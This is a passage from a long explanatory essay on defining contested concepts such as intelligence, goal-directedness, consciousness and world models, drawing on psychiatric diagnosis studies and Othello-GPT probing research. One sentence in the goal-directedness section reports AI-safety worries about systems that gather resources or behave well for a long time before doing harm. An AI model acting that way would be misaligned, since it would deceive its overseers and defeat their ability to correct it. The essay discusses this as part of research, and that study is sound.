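- *Cumulative intelligence* adds lifelong improvement through learning.
- *Full-spectrum intelligence* adds a long list that includes self-awareness, generality, feelings, purposefulness, language and education.

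Each kind adds features that are optional for the kinds before it. Rosenbloom tentatively proposes "adaptivity" as the essence of all three. He says consciousness has a similar, perhaps worse, problem, but he has not yet tried the method on it.

Rosenbloom distinguishes essences, which have to capture what is necessary for belonging to a set, from prototypes, which capture what is typical. He collected 88 contrasts from AI and cognitive science, such as rules versus neural networks, sorted them into three sets, and reduced each set to one core contrast, its essence. For example, he reduced 31 of them, including memory for how to do things versus memory for facts, to "asymmetric versus symmetric". No member of a set is closer to the core than any other, so Rosch and Mervis's typicality scores would have no role.

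Distance does matter when he compares technologies on the map that the three core contrasts produce. The rules in Soar, a program that models human thinking, differ from a simple neural network on one contrast and from planning on two. Soar's rules are therefore closer to the neural network, even though they and planning both belong to the symbolic tradition.

The method works only if the concept has necessary conditions that researchers can extract from the available definitions or examples. If Wittgenstein was right, the concept "game" has none. The definitions or examples must also differ in ways that go beyond the essence, or there is nothing to map. People are also supposed to agree on the essence. Rosenbloom admits that he took a short cut by relying on published definitions and his own judgement, so "adaptivity" is one researcher's proposal for a consensus. He thinks formal consultation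 would be better in the long run.

### Is "adaptivity" too thin?

An essence keeps only the features that every definition requires. Adding a definition can remove features from the essence but can't add any, so the essence is always at least as permissive as the most permissive definition, and it becomes easier to agree on as it excludes less.

Block's machine looks up a stored reply to everything the judge types. Both the machine and a thermostat adapt if adapting means responding suitably to circumstances, but neither does if it means learning from experience. Under the second definition, people will disagree about a language model whose internal settings no longer change after training, because some will count what it picks up within a conversation as learning and others won't. The dispute has then moved from "intelligent" to "adaptive", and Chalmers would advise them to ban "adaptive"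 as well.

Rosenbloom also treats the essences as ideals that real people and machines approximate. This is sensible, but it means that a system isn't excluded for being only partly adaptive, so someone still has to decide how close to the ideal it must be.

The map is more useful than the core in these disputes. Two people who disagree about whether a model is intelligent might still agree that it reasons well, uses language and doesn't improve over its lifetime. The same would probably be true of "world model". A core that everyone accepted, perhaps "carries information about the environment", would also cover the tic-tac-toe table, but the map would show what the table lacks.

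### Five tests for definitions of goal-directedness

Criteria can also test a definition before anyone applies it to a system. In 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI safety researchers had written about goal-directedness. They drew out five properties that a good definition should capture:

1. *Goals.* Not everything can count as a goal.
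2. *Explanation.* The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goals should predict its behaviour, compared with an account of its mechanism.
3. *Generalisation.* A more goal-directed system should adapt better when its environment changes.
4. *Far-sightedness.* A more goal-directed system should consider consequences further in the future.
5. *Competence.* A system needs only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but a more goal-directed one should pursue it more efficiently.

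The first property rules out defining a goal-directed system as one that maximises a utility function. A utility function gives each possible state or history of the world a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a rock that lies still maximises the function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it does so and 0 to every other history. The definition fails because it counts the rock, a clear negative example, as goal-directed.

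The review then compared four proposals.

| Proposed definition | What it captures | What it leaves out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance": we predict the system best by treating it as having beliefs and desires | Explanation, generalisation, efficiency | What a goal is, the long term, and what makes one explanation better than another |
| The same idea, with goals as simple utility functions | Also says what a goal is | How to measure simplicity |
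| Richard Ngo's six traits: self-awareness, planning, choosing by outcomes, large scale, coherence and flexibility | Explanation, generalisation, far-sightedness, efficiency | How to identify the internal concepts that make up the system's goals |
| Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical definition | What a goal is, generalisation, efficiency | The long term, and whether more goal-directed systems are easier to explain |

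Under Kosoy's definition, a system scores at least *g* if, for some goal, every strategy that does at least as well as the system takes at least *g* more bits to describe than the goal. The goal here includes the system's starting assumptions about the world. A goal written to fit the rock's exact history does not raise its score, because a strategy of doing nothing is even shorter to describe. A strong chess program scores much higher, because the goal of winning is short to describe but any strategy that plays as well is presumably long.

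The review rated Kosoy's definition and the utility-function version of Dennett's as the most promising, although Kosoy's doesn't mention long-term consequences. The reviewers evidently did not treat the five properties as strictly necessary. When Shah summarised the review as listing properties that "should be true" of goal-directed systems, they replied that they had only extracted the properties from the literature, to make people who propose definitions discuss them.

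One reader objected to the source of the tests, arguing that researchers should look for a definition that makes sense of the standard arguments about AI risk, and that if they can't find one, the arguments are wrong. Similarly, Shah thought the discussion of explanation was a reasonable account of what people mean by goal-directed behaviour, but he didn't expect the resulting definition to reveal much about risk.

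The authors agreed that the final aim was to assess those arguments, but they thought it would be extremely hard to prove directly that no property could make the arguments work. They preferred to make the existing cluster of ideas precise and then check whether the arguments held for it. If the arguments failed, that would be strong evidence against them in general, though the authors conceded that this was a bet. The reader answered that trying hard to find a concept that rescues the arguments would be better evidence, or at least complementary.

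The choice matters most for far-sightedness. The review found this requirement almost only in work on AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that gather resources or behave well for a long time before doing harm. A definition used in arguments about such systems has to include far-sightedness. But most people outside AI safety would call a frog's behaviour goal-directed when it snaps at a fly, even though the frog doesn't look far ahead. Far-sightedness should therefore get less weight than the review gave it in tests based on general usage, and more in tests based on the risk arguments.

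The same reader also suggested defining "goal-directed" by a paradigm case, a system that represents a possible future state of the world, compares plans for reaching it and acts on the best one. Other systems are goal-directed if they are "relevantly similar" to it. The reader liked this definition because it makes people ask what the classification is for. The authors thought it resembled Dennett's view. The reader partly agreed, but noted that Dennett has already decided which similarity is relevant, namely whether we can predict the system well by treating it like the paradigm.

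### Evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient

Planning can be evidence of goal-directedness even if the falcon does not plan. It only has to be more common among goal-directed systems than among others. Such a property is an indicator. Finding it raises our confidence that a system is goal-directed and failing to find it lowers that confidence, but neither result has to settle the question.

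The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led the best-known attempt to use indicators, a 2023 report on consciousness in AI. They and their colleagues drew 14 indicators from five scientific theories of consciousness. One of these theories is global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The group concluded that probably no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators.

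An earlier version said there were no obvious barriers to building *conscious* AI systems. This wording treated the indicators as a sufficient criterion for consciousness. Butlin and Long corrected it and added a note that a system with all the indicators might not be conscious.

*Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), which *Digital Minds in 2025* describes as an updated version of the report, presents the method again. The indicators are meant to inform people's "credences", or degrees of belief, about whether particular systems are conscious. The article also allows for indicators from theories on which running the right computation is not enough for consciousness.

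A property can be decisive according to one theory and still be only an indicator for someone who is unsure of that theory. Suppose Ana gives global workspace theory a 30% chance of being true, and takes it to mean that a system is conscious if and only if it has a workspace. If the theory is false, she gives the system a 2% chance of being conscious whether or not it has one. Her credence that the system is conscious should then be about 31% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) if she finds a workspace, and 1.4% if she finds that there is none. If Ben gives the theory only a 5% chance and otherwise agrees with her, finding a workspace should bring his credence to about 7%.

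In July 2026, Anthropic reported something like a workspace inside its language model Claude, which it called the "J-space". Once the pattern for "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning abilities. According to *The state of AI consciousness research*, the researchers take no position on whether Claude feels anything. Ana and Ben could accept every result of these experiments and still disagree strongly about whether it does.

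Larger models combine many indicators in a similar way. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) uses 206 indicators. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each indicator, and the model calculates what those estimates imply on several rival views of consciousness. It then averages the results, weighting each view by how credible people find it. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also combine indicators with credences in theories. They sort theories of consciousness by the level of description critical to each, from a system's outward behaviour to the way an organism interacts with its environment, and develop indicators for each level.

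## What happened when psychiatry tried both methods on the same patients?

Psychiatrists have no laboratory test for most mental disorders, so they diagnose people from descriptions. The first two editions of the American *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) described each disorder in a paragraph, and clinicians decided whether a patient matched it. In 1980 the third edition, DSM-III, replaced each paragraph with a list of symptoms and a rule for when they justified the diagnosis. Drew Westen, a psychologist at Emory University, later proposed returning to paragraphs in a more systematic form, and researchers have since used both methods, symptom counts and paragraphs, on the same patients.

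The manual changed because psychiatrists kept disagreeing about diagnoses. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, recount that about fifty years ago a joint project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who were more likely to diagnose mood disorders. The designers of DSM-III hoped that explicit criteria would end these disagreements.

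Westen argued for "prototype matching" in a 2012 forum in *World Psychiatry*. The clinician reads a paragraph that describes a typical patient and rates how well the real patient matches it, from 1 (little or no match) to 5 (a prototypical case). A rating of 4 or 5 counts as a diagnosis, and a 3 means the patient has significant features of the disorder. For post-traumatic stress disorder, the fourth edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM-IV) required at least one symptom of re-experiencing the trauma, three of avoidance or numbing, and two of heightened arousal. Westen's paragraph describes the same symptoms but doesn't require a set number of each kind.

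The two methods are more similar than they look. Westen points out that the counting rules were an attempt to make prototype matching precise, since a patient must have enough of the typical features but often doesn't need any particular one. Counting gives every feature on a list the same weight and fixes the cut-off in advance, while matching leaves the weights and the cut-off to the clinician.

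### Any five of nine

People with borderline personality disorder have an unstable self-image, unstable emotions and unstable relationships, and they tend to act impulsively and harm themselves. The DSM lists nine criteria, and a patient who meets any five of them qualifies. There are 126 ways to meet exactly five, 84 ways to meet six, 36 to meet seven, 9 to meet eight and 1 to meet all nine, which makes 256 combinations. (This is the number of possible combinations. Some may be rare or never occur.)

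Suppose Carla meets criteria 1 to 5 and Dan meets criteria 5 to 9. They get the same diagnosis, although they share only one criterion. Eva meets criteria 1 to 4, so she shares four criteria with Carla, but she doesn't get the diagnosis.

If all nine criteria are signs of one condition, it matters little which ones a patient shows. But if they are signs of several conditions, the diagnosis groups together people who may need different help. *Cluster analysis of personality traits in psychiatric patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that treatments reduce suicidal and impulsive behaviour more effectively than depressive symptoms, and suggests that the variety among patients may be part of the reason. Researchers who have looked for subtypes disagree about how many there are. *Unveiling the Layers of Borderline Personality Disorder* observes that the current manual, DSM-5, acknowledges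 the variety but names no subtypes.

A clinician who matched Carla and Dan to a paragraph would probably give both a middling score, since each lacks four of the nine features. The score describes them better than a plain "yes" but still doesn't show that they differ.

### What 291 clinicians found

The largest direct comparison is by Westen, Shedler and Bradley (2006), in *A Prototype Approach to Personality Disorder Diagnosis*. They recruited 291 experienced psychiatrists and psychologists from a random national sample in the United States. To stop clinicians from choosing textbook cases, they asked each one to describe the last suitable patient seen in the previous week. The clinicians completed a checklist of all the DSM-IV criteria for personality disorders, then rated the same patient against paragraphs describing antisocial, borderline, histrionic and narcissistic personality disorders.

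About half the clinicians used paragraphs that combined other clinicians' descriptions of an ideal case. The other half used paragraphs from a statistical analysis that had grouped descriptions of real patients without using the DSM's categories.

| | Symptom counts | Paragraphs from ideal cases | Paragraphs from real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between disorders | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
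| Patients with at least one of the four diagnoses | 50.2% | 35.9% | 32.7% |
| Average number of these diagnoses per diagnosed patient | 1.7 | 1.31 | 1.21 |

When disorders are highly correlated, patients who score high on one tend to score high on the others, so a second diagnosis adds little information. Matching reduced the correlation. The drop from 0.47 to 0.17 was statistically significant, and the drop to 0.28 narrowly missed the usual threshold.

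The paragraphs were longer and richer than the DSM's lists, but that can't be the main reason for the result. The clinicians had also rated their patients against one-sentence summaries of the DSM disorders, and the median correlation for those ratings was 0.24. Perhaps clinicians who judge a patient as a whole settle on one main problem and rate the others lower. This could be good judgement, or they could be overlooking a second disorder, which some patients really do have.

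Westen, Shedler and Bradley compared the diagnoses with how well patients coped in daily life, how they responded to treatment, and their histories of childhood abuse and family illness. The correlations were similar under every method, and in places slightly higher for the paragraphs based on real patients. If the ratings reflected tunnel vision, they should have predicted these facts less well. However, the same clinician supplied both the diagnosis and the other facts. The researchers argue that any bias should have favoured the familiar DSM diagnoses. That is only partly convincing, because a clinician's general impression of a patient could affect an overall rating more than it affects answers to a checklist.

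Around 70% of the clinicians rated the paragraphs as better or much better than the DSM method on ease of use, communication, capturing important information and general usefulness. About 10% preferred the DSM, and 20% saw no difference. The checklist they had just completed covered every personality disorder, while the paragraphs covered only four, so the comparison may have made counting seem more laborious than it had to be.

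### Do two clinicians give the same patient the same rating?

Westen, DeFife and colleagues (2010), in *Prototype Personality Diagnosis in Clinical Practice*, tested how well raters agreed on 65 outpatients. Advanced doctoral students interviewed each patient for about four and a half hours over three meetings, then rated how closely the patient matched each paragraph. Other clinicians watched the videotapes and made their own ratings. The median correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.72 for the six main disorders, ranging from 0.56 for narcissistic to 0.77 for paranoid, and 0.74 for five further subtypes. Ratings of *different* disorders had median correlations of only 0.17 and 0.11, so the raters were not just agreeing about who was most unwell.

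These figures are high, but most of the raters were students in the same clinical programme, and they saw the same interviews. A correlation can also be high when clinicians disagree about who has a disorder. If one clinician rates four patients 1, 2, 3 and 3, and another rates them 2, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is 1, but the first diagnoses nobody and the second diagnoses two people. Michael First, a psychiatrist who has worked on both the American and the international manuals, objected in the *World Psychiatry* forum that the whole diagnosis depends on the difference between a 3 and a 4, yet Westen gives no guidance on how much of the paragraph a patient must match to earn a 4.

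A later study, *Reliability of DSM and empirically derived prototype diagnosis* (Nagar, Westen and Nakash, 2018), helps to explain where the advantage of matching comes from. It covered 80 clinicians and 170 patients at eight community clinics in Israel. Each patient's clinician and an independent expert interviewer both assessed the patient under three systems: DSM symptom counts, paragraphs based on DSM-IV, and paragraphs derived from data. Their agreement on the paragraph ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.79 for most of the mood and anxiety disorders.

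Graded ratings produced better agreement than yes-or-no diagnoses. The graded systems did not differ significantly from one another, though a study of this size could have missed a small difference. A clinician who reports "seven of nine symptoms" therefore seems about as reliable as one who reports "4 out of 5 for match". Most of the gain in reliability probably comes from letting clinicians give a graded answer, which both methods allow. Reduced overlap and clinicians' preferences are better arguments for the paragraphs than reliability is.

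### Checking the criteria afterwards

A team in Rio de Janeiro studied how often the two methods disagree when the same doctor uses both. Trainee psychiatrists there normally diagnose by comparing patients with a mental picture of each disorder. In *Intra-rater Kappa Accuracy of Prototype and ICD-10 Operational Criteria-Based Diagnoses*, Rocha Neto, Sinem and colleagues (2022) had trainees review their diagnoses against the criteria in ICD-10, the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases*. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.77 overall, 0.91 for schizophrenia and related disorders, and 0.58 for personality disorders. Only three of the 30 trainees invited took part, and reluctance to overrule their own diagnoses may have raised the agreement.

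In a second study, 17 trainees did the same exercise with five patients each. Rocha Neto, Lessa and colleagues (2024) called their report *Operational criteria application does not change clinicians' opinion on the diagnosis*, but the trainees changed 29.4% of the diagnoses. The title's claim is based on a statistical test that checks whether the total for each category changes, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. For instance, the number of patients diagnosed with bipolar disorder went from 13 to 14, but only nine patients had that diagnosis both times. The researchers themselves stress that about a fifth of all the diagnoses changed in a way that could affect treatment.

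Trainees revised 5% of their diagnoses of schizophrenia and related disorders, but between 29% and 58% in every other group, with depression the highest. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the authors conclude that no group seems more prone to change. A larger study would be needed to show whether diagnosis by typical picture and diagnosis by checklist agree more often for some disorders than for others. Nobody followed up with the patients, so the study doesn't show which diagnoses were right.

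### What the critics wanted to keep

Allen Frances, who had led the work on DSM-IV, wrote in the same forum that criteria had rescued psychiatry. He said the old paragraphs were so unreliable that research was virtually impossible, and that the criteria gave researchers around the world a common language. If "depression" means different things in two countries, a trial of a treatment for it in one is of little use in the other. Frances conceded that people had oversold the reliability of DSM-III, which was excellent only with trained interviewers and selected patients. He thought busy clinicians would not read Westen's paragraphs any more than they read the criteria.

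Oye Gureje, a psychiatrist at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, feared that people would write local versions of the paragraphs to suit themselves and lose the common language. Pichet Udomratn, from Thailand, wanted local versions. He described women in southern Thailand who experience panic as "wind" rising from the abdomen towards the heart, and argued that a paragraph for Thai clinicians should include this. Both had a point, since a description that fits local patients better is harder to compare with those used elsewhere.

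Jerome Wakefield objected to basing diagnosis on similarity at all. He cited an experiment in which researchers told children about a raccoon that had been painted and altered to look and smell like a skunk. Kindergarten children said it was now a skunk, but children of about ten said it was still a raccoon. Wakefield thought diagnosis should likewise depend on what causes the symptoms, and that matching by similarity would label too many healthy people as ill. For example, someone whose husband has just died may closely resemble a person with major depression.

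This objection applies to counting symptoms too, because many bereaved people have enough to reach the cut-off for depression. DSM-IV dealt with this by adding an exception for recent grief. A paragraph could include the same exception, although Wakefield would reply that every such rule turns the paragraph back into a set of criteria.

Advocates of matching also produced much of the evidence for it. Westen co-wrote the American comparison, the study of videotaped interviews and the Israeli study. He and Jonathan Shedler hold the copyright in the assessment tool from which their team derived the paragraphs. Westen and colleagues say that three research teams found that clinicians preferred prototypes, but Westen co-wrote two of the three papers they cite. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the Israeli study reported that matching was no more reliable than graded symptom counts. But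 independent replications would be stronger evidence than further studies by the same group.

The evidence for criteria also has weaknesses. The only study to compare DSM-II and DSM-III head to head found no difference in reliability, according to First. In 2025, Boberg and colleagues gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and asked for an ICD-10 diagnosis. Pairs of doctors agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. For the three cases of schizophrenia, between 37% and 54% of doctors chose the diagnosis the researchers had settled on in advance, compared with 94% for bipolar disorder. The doctors may not have checked the criteria one by one, so the problem could be the criteria or how people use them.

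Boberg and colleagues also point out that the standard for agreement has dropped. In the 1970s, researchers called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. In the DSM-5 field trials, a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good", and the results were 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.28 for depression.

### The mixed form in ICD-11

The World Health Organization combined the two methods in the next edition, ICD-11, and published its manual for clinicians in March 2024. According to First, the manual gives each disorder's essential features, typical features, boundary with normality, differences from similar disorders, usual course, and variation with age and culture. It has no 5-point scale and avoids exact cut-offs that nobody can justify.

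The essential features work roughly like necessary criteria, the typical features like a prototype, and the boundaries like negative examples. Describing the boundaries separately answers part of Wakefield's objection. *Prolonged grief disorder for ICD-11* reports a study in which 1,738 clinicians from 76 countries read standard case descriptions. Using the new guidelines, they could reliably tell the disorder from normal grief.

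*The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability of diagnoses* (Reed, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) tested draft guidelines on 1,806 patients in 13 countries. Two clinicians attended the same interview and made separate diagnoses, with little training in the guidelines and no set list of questions. Kappa ranged from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. Agreement was better than in the trials of the ICD-10 guidelines, even though the method of those trials had probably inflated their results.

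Reed and colleagues say that these figures are not comparable with the poor ones for DSM-5, so the difference doesn't show that the mixed form works better. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient at different times, so they could disagree because the patient had told them different things. Reed and colleagues also had no group of clinicians who used only paragraphs or only criteria, so nobody knows which part of the mixed form helped. Several of the researchers had helped to develop ICD-11.

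Personality disorders may be the hardest case for the new guidelines, as they were for the trainees in Rio. *The ICD-11 classification of personality disorders* warns that clinicians may struggle to choose an overall level of severity when a patient has features of more than one level, and that the guidelines' flexibility may reduce reliability somewhat.

### What carries over to AI

The Israeli result is probably the most useful for AI. People who argue over whether a system is goal-directed can disagree about whether to count test results or judge resemblance, and about whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a grade. In psychiatry, the choice between a yes-or-no answer and a grade mattered more for agreement. Researchers could therefore start by reporting grades under whichever method they prefer. A regulator who needs a yes or a no will still face First's problem of deciding where a 3 ends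 and a 4 begins.

The two designs for measuring agreement would also work for AI. Suppose one laboratory says that a language model has a world model and another says that it doesn't. They may have run different experiments, or they may apply the term differently to the same results. To find out, someone could give a group of researchers the same file of experiments on one system and ask each whether it has a world model, as in the ICD-11 trials. Separate teams could then run their own experiments on the system, as in the DSM-5 trials. If agreement is poor even with a shared file, the definition needs work. If agreement is good with the file but poor when teams work separately, the experiments need work.

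AI researchers would find it harder to reach such high agreement on prototypes. The students who reached 0.72 had all learned diagnosis in Rio. Each trainee there follows about 100 outpatients a year under senior psychiatrists, so their mental pictures of a disorder have plenty of time to converge. AI researchers come from reinforcement learning, linguistics, neuroscience and philosophy, and many have examined only a few systems closely. If each rated a new system against "a typical goal-directed agent", they would probably have different agents in mind. A written description of the typical agent would help, but they would first have to agree on what it should say.

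AI also lacks a population like the one from which Westen's team derived its paragraphs. The statistical method needs many separate cases, and patients are plentiful and alike in most respects. There are only a few families of leading AI models, and ten versions of one model are more like one patient seen ten times than ten patients. The families differ more from each other, and from a chess program or a robot, than patients differ from one another. Developers replace their models so quickly that a description of the typical AI agent of 2024 would already be out of date, while a description of depression written in 1980 still fits many people.

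Psychiatrists rely heavily on agreement between experts because they have few other ways to check a diagnosis. They can't copy a patient, repeat the same interview a thousand times from the same starting point, or alter one belief to see what the patient does next. Researchers with full access to an AI system can easily do the first two and at least attempt the third, so they have less excuse for treating agreement as proof that the experts are right.

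## Does finding the state of the world inside a network show that it has a world model?

Researchers can measure everything that happens inside a neural network. But even if a probe can read the position of every piece on a game board from the network's activations, the network may not have a model of the game. Li and colleagues wrote their 2025 definition to specify when it does. The definition has one basic requirement, plus further conditions that mostly exclude cases in which a probe succeeds for an uninteresting reason.

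### The diagram, one arrow at a time

The definition starts with the world, *W*. In one of their examples, *W* is a living room, and a neural network steers a robot vacuum cleaner around it. A camera's image of the room is the network's input data, *X*. The first arrow, α, runs from *W* to *X* and represents this observation.

The network turns the image into commands for the motors, its output *Y*. We can split this process at any layer. The first part, *f*₁, turns the image into activations, *Z*, and the second, *f*₂, turns those activations into commands.

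The last item, *M*, is a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. Two arrows lead to it. One, φ₁, comes directly from the world, since a person could look at the room and mark the robot's position on the plan. The other, *g*, is the probe, which comes from the activations.

```
X ──f₁──▶ Z ──f₂──▶ Y
▲         │
α         g
│         ▼
W ──φ₁──▶ M
```

The network contains a world model if both routes from *W* to *M* give the same answer:

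φ₁ = *g* ∘ *f*₁ ∘ α

The equation means that reading the robot's position from the activations gives the same result as looking at the room. Real networks make mistakes, so it only has to hold approximately. Li and colleagues say that how closely depends on the context.

### Why both maps must be simple

Without a further restriction, every network would contain a world model. We could pick any function *g*, however complicated, call its results *M*, and define φ₁ as whatever we get by following the other three arrows. The two routes would then agree by definition.

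A complicated *g* could also compute the state itself. A camera image usually contains enough information to locate the robot. If we attached a powerful vision program to a network that had barely processed the image, the program would find the robot's position, but we would learn only that *f*₁ hadn't destroyed the information.

Researchers therefore have to choose a class of simple functions for *g* in advance. They usually choose linear functions, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results. Some read a single neuron or allow a very small network. The choice is harder for φ₁, because nobody has a mathematical description of a living room. Li and colleagues accept any function that a person can understand, and admit that this class is vague.

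Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to indicate whether a review was favourable, as accurately as the best systems of the time. The world includes the reviewers and their feelings, the data are the texts, and *M* is the writer's sentiment. People who label reviews as positive or negative carry out φ₁, and *g* only reads that neuron.

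### Learned, emergent, causal and local

A network may represent a world model only because its data already contain the model. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if no function as simple as *g* can extract it directly from the data *X*. Their example is word co-occurrence. Simple linear summaries of how often words appear near one another in a large body of text already reflect gender and the relation between countries and their capitals. A network that received such counts as input could "represent" these facts without having learned them.

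Partial measurements can also reveal a lot about a system. Floris Takens proved that 2*n* + 1 successive readings from one sensor are generally enough to reconstruct a system with *n* hidden quantities. A network that seems to represent those quantities may therefore be doing little more than storing its recent inputs.

Li and colleagues apply this caution to Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to read the locations of places from language models. They say it would take more work to show that the models had learned this geography. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) did part of that work by measuring how well the spelling of a place's name predicts its location. For places around the world, spelling explained 61% of the variation in location, while the probe on the largest model explained 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explained 33% and the probes explained 22% and 36%,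 so those probes are no evidence of a city map. The worldwide result shows that the model adds information beyond the spelling of the names, but it could have learned this from word co-occurrence in its training text, so Li and colleagues' caution still applies.

The model may also be present only because the task demands it. If researchers train a network to report the sentiment of a text, nobody should be surprised to find sentiment in its activations. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* only if no simple function can extract it from the output, *Y*. (Other researchers use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different matter.)

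A third possibility is that the network contains the information but doesn't use it. Suppose one half of the activations contains a world model and *f*₂ reads only the other half. A probe would succeed even though the world model had no effect on the output. A world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output as predicted. Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the value of the sentiment neuron. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was zero and positive ones when it was one. A world model is "causally complete" if the output depends on nothing else. This one isn't, because the neuron doesn't determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues expect to find causally complete models only in artificial tasks.

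The last condition, *local*, is a concession. A world model is local if it holds for only part of the world. One language model tracked the results of actions described in English within a small artificial setting, but nobody had evidence that it did so for other kinds of text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

### What happens to the lookup tables

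Li and colleagues mention the tic-tac-toe table to show that perfect behaviour isn't enough, but they don't test it against their conditions. It fails two of them. A model of the board inside the program isn't emergent, because the program's output is the board. The model isn't learned either, because a linear function can compute the board from the list of moves. Marks never change in tic-tac-toe, so a square contains an X exactly when one of X's moves was on that square.

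This second reason has the odd consequence that if *g* must be linear, no network that reads such a list can have a *learned* model of a tic-tac-toe board, even if it tracks the board accurately.

Othello is a harder case because its discs change colour during the game. Imagine a table that lists the legal next moves after every possible sequence of Othello moves. Like Block's conversation machine, it would be far too big to build. Suppose each row has its own neuron, which switches on when the game so far matches that row. A linear probe could assign the right board to every neuron, so it would never be wrong. No linear function can get the board from the list of moves, and the legal moves don't reveal the whole board either. If we switched on a different row's neuron instead, the output would change to the moves that are legal on that row's board. The table therefore has a learned, emergent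 and causal world model.

Li and colleagues suggest a check that excludes the lookup table. When *Z* is much larger than *X*, researchers can replace *f*₁ with a random function and see whether a probe can still find the board. With as many neurons as there are possible games, it can, so the probe's success can't be credited to *f*₁. In practice, a probe trained on some rows of the table would also be useless on the others. But the definition requires only that a suitable *g* exists, so it doesn't exclude the table without the random-function check, which Li and colleagues treat as optional.

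### Othello-GPT

The best-known candidate for a world model inside a sequence predictor is Othello-GPT. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built it to find out whether such networks only memorise surface patterns. Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs the player's colour. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", with no rules or description of the board, and learned to predict the next move.

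The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on games with that opening, it made illegal choices 0.02% of the time.

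**Is there a simple map from the activations to the board?** At first there didn't seem to be one. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a probe may itself compute the board. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, which is some evidence against this.

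Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the question by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and reached 99.6% accuracy. The first linear probes failed because people had chosen the wrong categories, black and white. The players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. To work out a disc's colour, a probe has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that. Nanda and colleagues warn about "projecting our preconceptions" onto networks.

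To test whether the network had learned the board or the moves already gave it away, Garg worked out how much of the board can be predicted from a record of who placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. This record gives the right answer for about 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it is no evidence that the network had learned anything. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which closes 92% of the gap between the simple record and a perfect score. The network therefore adds mainly the changes of colour, which a list of moves doesn't show directly.

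The output probably doesn't force the network to represent the board. The output is a probability for each possible next move. An occupied square and an empty square where a move would be illegal both get a probability near zero, so a simple function of the output can't tell them apart.

To test whether the network uses the board state their probe found, Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or wrongly included move as an error. The network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results on these boards matter most because the network can't have memorised which moves are legal on them.

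Nanda and colleagues got similar results by just adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations, with 0.10 errors against 2.72. They could also erase a disc (0.02 against 2.73). Both teams got their best results by editing several layers. Li and colleagues explain that changing one layer works less well because unedited information about earlier moves still reaches later layers.

The network's model of the board covers most of the game, but not all of its predictions seem to depend on it. From about the middle of the game, the network often worked out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses a shortcut when the board is nearly full, since most of the remaining empty squares are then legal moves. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use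 both methods.

Othello-GPT therefore does well on every condition, at least when trained on random games. A second version was trained on about 112,000 games between human players. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of board squares. This version also does badly on behavioural tests.

The result doesn't depend on one network design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They found the board's layout in all seven, with up to 99% accuracy on a matching task that used no labelled examples.

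### A world model made of many narrow rules

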